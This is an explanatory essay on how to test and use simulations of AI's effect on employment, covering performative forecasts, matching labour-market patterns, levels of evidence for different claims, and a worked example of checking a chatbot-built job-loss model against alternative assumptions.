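Unlike groundwater, people respond to forecasts about them, such as forecasts about jobs. Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it predicts. In the simulation of AI evaluation, funders give more money to developers with high benchmark scores, which makes scoring well more valuable.

Suppose 10% of a state's clerks would lose their jobs if nobody prepared, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to enough retraining to save half a point. If the state publishes a forecast of 10%, only 5% of clerks lose their jobs and the model appears to have been wrong by a factor of two. The only forecast that would come true is the value of f that solves

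f = 10 − 0.5f

which is about 6.7%.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose 4% of clerks would lose their jobs if no forecast were published, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads managers to cut another half a point because they expect their competitors to do the same. A forecast of 8% would then be exactly right, although it caused half of the losses. Comparing a published forecast with the outcome therefore tests the model and people's reaction to the forecast together.

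Publishing results as scenarios helps because a state that retrains its clerks changes one of the scenario's conditions, which doesn't refute the model. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that scenarios are useful for planning partly because people have some control over which future happens. But scenarios, like forecasts, may influence behaviour. A better test would compare similar places that did and didn't receive a forecast, or record how each government and firm responded.

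### Patterns to match together

The short record contains some measurements that a model of AI and jobs should reproduce together. Unemployment in the US was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, according to Fortune (2026). Chopra and colleagues cite payroll data showing a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite a study of job postings at 285,000 firms, in which demand shifted from entry-level workers to experienced ones. Anthropic also reports weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations.

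| Measured pattern | Model that fails to match it |
|---|---|
| AI use is growing fast, but overall unemployment is low | Jobs disappear as soon as firms adopt AI |
| Young workers' employment has fallen in exposed occupations compared with others | A general slowdown reduces hiring equally in all occupations |
| The fall in demand is mainly for non-senior jobs | AI reduces hiring equally at every level of seniority |
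| AI use is highest in computing jobs and in states such as Washington and California | Firms adopt AI at random |

Each pattern alone can be explained in several ways. Suppose firms in exposed occupations hire a fifth fewer people at every level. If 40% of junior workers and 10% of senior workers leave their jobs each year, junior employment falls by 13% in two years and senior employment by 4%. An equal cut in hiring can therefore reproduce the payroll figures for young workers, even if AI is no better at junior work than at senior work. But job postings would then fall by the same percentage at both levels, and the study of postings found that they did not.

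Other measurements are less useful. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed, so a model shouldn't be marked down for not predicting a fall in those wages. Axios reports that workers' share of income reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, but that share was already shrinking, and many causes other than AI could explain the decline. The Anthropic Institute's model starts from 60%, probably because it defines the share differently, so comparing the 53% with its scenarios would make its extreme scenario seem half complete.

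None of the simulations above can yet be tested against all four patterns. The Iceberg Index doesn't change over time, and the Anthropic Institute's model doesn't distinguish junior from senior workers. The Chinese model includes workers' ages but no firms that post jobs, and the insurance model has firms but no workers. A model that could be tested against all four would need workers at different levels of seniority, firms that decide whom to hire, and tasks that AI can do to different degrees. Researchers have already published data on all three.

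## How much evidence does each use of a simulation need?

A simulation that can't match all four labour-market patterns may still be useful for purposes other than forecasting, each of which needs its own tests. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons besides prediction to build a model, including explaining a pattern, deciding what data to collect, finding the range of plausible outcomes and disciplining policy debate.

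### What a model can be for

A model predicts, in the strict sense, if it gives usefully accurate answers about data the modeller doesn't yet know. It explains if it shows how a mechanism could have produced something people have observed. Scientists can often do one without the other. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict when the next one will strike. Physicists could predict how much a heated gas would expand long before they could explain it by the motion of molecules.

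Two other uses involve no claim about what happened or will happen. Theoretical exploration examines what a set of rules produces under many conditions. Illustration gives one clear example of an idea, as Schelling's counters did. People also use models to describe a particular case, suggest analogies and help a group discuss a shared problem. In northern Thailand, cattle herders and forestry officials tried grazing methods on a simulation of the land they were disputing, and then agreed to test new pastures together in the field.

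Problems arise when people use a model for a purpose it wasn't built for. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a team working for the Club of Rome used a simple simulation to show how delayed feedback could make the world's population collapse. The book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but it also said that the model could already help decision-makers. Many readers treated the model as a forecast, and critics attacked it on that basis.

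Farmers in the Cévennes, in southern France, played a role-playing game based on a simulation of pine trees invading their pastures, then asked to use the same simulation to plan how to manage the land. That simulation was only meant to support discussion, so the researchers built a new version with a finer map.

### Three levels of claim

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers who use language-model agents should match their tests to the strength of their claims, and they distinguish three levels. An exploratory claim suggests a possibility worth studying and needs only modest checks, such as showing that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or language model. A mechanism claim is about why something happens, for example that polarisation comes from people choosing like-minded contacts. To support one, researchers should also vary the agents' descriptions, memory, interactions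 and surroundings, and how they measure the results. A policy claim is about what an intervention would do, and needs the most testing because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a reliable prediction.

Simulations also need more testing when the stakes are higher or the agents can behave more freely. To keep the work manageable, Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the choices most closely tied to the claimed mechanism. To test a claim about stable cooperation, for instance, researchers should vary the persona's format before varying how the program displays the game's history. They should try several alternatives for each choice instead of two, and use several families of language model before making a claim about language-model agents in general.

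These tests measure whether a result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong. Ye and colleagues accept this and treat the tests as a way to find out whether a result is worth comparing with reality. They expect even a result that passes to be weaker evidence than a study of people.

Their ranking also needs a qualification, because some policy claims require less accuracy than others. CovidSim's finding about mitigation, for example, could hold even if its estimate of the death toll were far off. Someone who claims that one policy beats another needs to test many versions of the model, but may not need any of them to predict the right number.

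The table sets out the least that a modeller should do for each kind of claim, whoever or whatever makes the agents' decisions.

| Claim | Minimum tests | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: "This could happen" | Check that the program follows its description, and read the rules | The pattern comes from a bug, or a rule dictates it |
| Theoretical exploration: "These rules lead to this" | Many runs over the whole stated range of parameters, small changes to the rules, an independent rebuild | An arbitrary change, such as who acts first, removes the pattern |
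| Explanation: "This mechanism produced what we observed" | The tests above, evidence that people or firms follow the rules, several patterns at once, a rival mechanism | A model without the mechanism matches the patterns equally well |
| Scenario: "If this happens, that will follow" | Other defensible rules under the same conditions | Other rules give a clearly different result |
| Policy comparison: "A works better than B" | What-if tests, and both policies in every rival version that fits the data | A plausible version reverses the ranking |
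| Forecast: "This will happen" | Several forecasts on record before the events, compared with a simple rule | The simple rule does as well |

The evidence requirements do not simply accumulate from one row to the next. A forecaster with a long record of success doesn't need to know why her model works, as long as the future resembles the period in which it worked. Someone forecasting AI's effect on jobs can't count on that resemblance, so she also needs evidence about the mechanism.

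### A ten-minute model of job losses

Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot to simulate how many jobs AI will destroy. Ten minutes later she has a program and a chart. The program contains 1,000 firms, and 2% of them use AI at the start. The other firms copy them as in model A, where every firm can eventually use AI. A firm that adopts AI immediately cuts a fifth of its jobs. The chart shows losses rising slowly at first, then steeply, to 19% of all jobs after ten years.

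The first check is to calculate the last point on the chart by hand. About 94% of firms adopt AI during the ten years and each cuts 20% of its jobs, so total job losses are 0.94 × 0.20, or about 19%. The simulated firms affect the timing of the losses, but the headline figure is the product of two numbers that the chatbot chose.

Next, she can ask the chatbot to list every rule and the source of every number, and compare the list with the code. This shows her that nobody in the program ever finds another job. She can also set the job cut to zero and check that the losses disappear.

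Rerunning the program is easy too, but it could mislead her. In a typical run, the figure for year five is about one percentage point away from the average, because chance affects how quickly the first firms attract imitators. The figure for year ten hardly varies between runs, since nearly every firm has adopted AI by then. A hundred runs would therefore all end near 19%, and the chart would look very reliable.

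Changing the rules is much more revealing. Suppose that half of the people out of work at the start of each year find new jobs that year, or that only 30% of firms can ever use AI, as in model B. The table gives the share of workers who are out of a job because of AI.

| Version | After two years | At the peak | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's program | 1.1% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Only 30% of firms can use AI | 1.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
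| Half of those out of work find jobs each year | 0.9% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Both changes | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The chart works fairly well as an illustration. In all four versions, more than twice as many jobs are lost in the third year as in the first. So if firms copy each other, small losses at first don't show that the losses will stay small.

The chart doesn't explain anything that has happened. The program has only one kind of worker, so it can't reproduce the relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. The price model would produce the same curve.

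The chart doesn't support a forecast of 19% either. The four versions differ by only 0.2 percentage points after two years but range from 0.3% to 19% after ten. The journalist's guess that half of the jobless find work each year is no better supported than the chatbot's implicit guess of zero, but she has learned that the result depends on the rate she assumes.

### Fitting the model to the question

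Troost and colleagues set out a twelve-step protocol for keeping a model fit for its purpose. In the first three steps, which come before any modelling, the modeller states the exact question, works out what an answer requires, and lists the available knowledge and data. She decides, for example, whether the answer must be right in absolute terms or only in comparison with another option, and whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse.

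In steps four to nine, she chooses the model. She asks whether past data represent the situation she cares about, divides the model into parts, and lists the versions of each part that match what people know. She also records plausible versions that she won't test. Then she checks whether the remaining candidates would behave differently in the recorded situations. If they would, she fits them to the data and compares them with a simple benchmark, such as continuing the trend.

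In the last three steps, the modeller interprets the fit, runs every remaining version of the model, and compares the spread of results with the accuracy needed to answer the question. If the spread is too wide, she should report that present knowledge is not enough to answer it. Troost and colleagues consider this as valuable a result as any other.

Testing parts of a model separately is especially useful when nobody has yet observed the situation it simulates. They give the example of a model of farmers in a warmer climate. Its forecasts of farmers' incomes can't be tested yet, but the part that simulates plant growth can be tested in regions that are already warm. Similarly, a modeller could use records of ordinary layoffs to test a rule for how laid-off workers find jobs. She would still have to argue that workers would find jobs about as easily after many firms cut staff at once.

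Troost and colleagues also show that the same model can support one conclusion but not its opposite. If simulated farmers go hungry even though they foresee the effects of climate change perfectly, make the best possible choices and always help each other, real farmers probably will too, and the case for government help is strong. But if the simulated farmers do well, we can't conclude that real farmers will, because they lack those advantages.

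This model is meant to give an upper limit on farmers' income, so a good test is to look for real farmers who earned more than it allows, rather than to check whether it predicts the average. A model of AI and jobs could work the same way. If simulated workers knew about every vacancy and took any job they could do, and many still had no work a year later, real workers would probably fare worse, provided the model didn't understate the number of vacancies.

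Under the protocol, the form of the result also depends on how much uncertainty remains. A single number is appropriate only when there is very little uncertainty from the model, chance and future conditions. If the modeller knows the probabilities, she can give a probabilistic forecast. If there are a few possible models and futures, she can say what would happen in each, as Korinek and colleagues do in their scenarios. If uncertainty from all three sources is high, as in the journalist's case, she can only use the model to explore.

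The protocol has no pass mark. Troost and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold for a good enough fit is subjective unless it follows from the question itself. Even so, answering the first question and listing the untested versions takes a few minutes, and the journalist could ask the chatbot to help with both.

### Running many plausible models

The method for exploring under high uncertainty is older than language models. Bankes (1992) wrote *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* for the US Army, which could not test its combat models by repeating a world war. He argued that when experiments can't show which model is right, no conclusion is safe until the analyst has examined other models. A run then gives information about the model, and the analyst looks for conclusions that hold in every plausible model.

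Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through a complicated argument but gives them no reason to believe it. He expects the final product to be a chain of reasoning that readers can inspect, and it may not mention a computer model.

He also warns against making one model ever more detailed. He tells a fictional story about military planners who include every factor that might matter in a combat simulation. The program grows to millions of lines, testing all of its inputs becomes impossible, and the planners eventually abandon it and start on its successor. In his view, detail without validation provides only "the illusion of realism". He proposes several small models instead, each designed for a specific question.

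Researchers at RAND, where Bankes worked, later turned this approach into a procedure called Robust Decision Making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says its aim is better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best action for it, but here they start with a proposed plan and look for conditions in which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle: define the decision, run the plans through many cases, identify the kinds of cases in which a plan does badly, and weigh the trade-offs or return to the start with a better plan.

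The four versions of the journalist's model illustrate this. Suppose a state can choose no programme, a fixed training programme, or a scheme that grows with the number of people out of work. Without a programme, the versions imply losses of 95, 38, 35 and 11 years of work per 100 workers over the decade. The fixed programme costs the equivalent of 20 years of work and halves the losses. The growing scheme costs the equivalent of 3 years to set up and, after allowing for its other costs, reduces the losses by a fifth. The table gives the total cost of each option, and the last column shows the largest amount by which that total exceeds the cheapest option's under the same version.

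| Option | Chatbot's program | 30% of firms | New jobs | Both changes | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 95.0 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 27.5 |
| Fixed programme | 67.5 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Growing scheme | 79.0 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 11.8 | 11.5 |

The growing scheme does tolerably well in all four versions, so the state can prefer it without knowing which version is right. But it is the safer choice only if it reduces losses by more than about 17%. If it reduced them by only a tenth, its largest excess would be 21, and the fixed programme would be safer. The state could run a small pilot to find out whether the reduction is large enough, which would be far easier than forecasting AI adoption ten years ahead.

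Whoever decides which versions are plausible strongly influences the answer. The fixed programme is attractive mainly because of the chatbot's program, in which nobody finds new work for ten years. If the state rejects that version as absurd, the fixed programme drops from second place to last.

More versions can also make the results hard to use. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios* cites a study that found 441 workable ways for Europe to become carbon neutral, and another that produced 1,968 options for a fully renewable European electricity system. Most decision-makers couldn't compare that many, so analysts need to identify the few conditions that separate success from failure, such as the 17% mark here.

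### Models and unaided intuition

Some would object that strict standards leave decision-makers with only intuition, which nobody validates either. When people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a migration will unfold is already using a model, one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested.

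Writing assumptions down makes them easier to check. Someone with a hunch that AI will destroy a fifth of all jobs might never notice that the hunch assumes nobody finds new work, but anyone who reads a program's rules can find that assumption and change it. Decisions also can't always wait for better evidence. *Incorporating social determinants of health into agent-based models of HIV transmission* notes that public health officials have to act on limited information, and suggests Robust Decision Making for such cases.

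But an explicit model isn't necessarily more accurate than a hunch. Epstein's argument is also weaker when a chatbot chooses the rules, because the program then replaces the journalist's hidden assumptions with others she hasn't read, instead of spelling hers out.

Decision-makers also have a third option, which is to assume that unemployment won't change. Suppose it is 4.2% today, 4.3% a year later and 4.4% the year after. That forecast would be wrong by 0.1 and then 0.2 percentage points. Adding the chatbot's losses to today's rate would give 4.6% and 5.3%, which are wrong by 0.3 and 0.9 points. A model that can't beat the "no change" rule gives no reason to abandon the rule for short-term forecasts. But beating it would be only a start. If unemployment did reach 5.3% in the second year, all four versions would beat the rule and still disagree about year ten.

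A bad model can also do more harm than a vague hunch, because its output looks exact. Bankes warned that models can create an "illusion of analytic certainty" and that poor models can replace careful thinking. He based this on experience with policy studies, not on an experiment with readers. Fortune's headline about the Iceberg Index and the Covid-19 Inquiry's use of "established" fit his warning. Both overstated model results, but two cases can't show how often this happens or whether a chart makes it worse.

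Researchers could separate the effect of the chart from that of the claim by giving some readers the journalist's chart, others the sentence "AI might destroy a fifth of jobs", and others the sentence with a list of the model's rules. They would then ask all the readers for their own estimates and how sure they are. If the chart made people surer than the sentence did, its precision would be persuading them without adding evidence.

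Sterman (1985), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, asked whether ordinary people could learn to judge models, or whether modelling would remain "the special magic of a technical priesthood". Chatbots have made building a model easy for nearly everyone, but judging one still takes work. The journalist can make that easier for her readers by drawing all four versions on the same chart and writing the assumption behind each line beside it. Readers would then see that the lines start together and end far apart.
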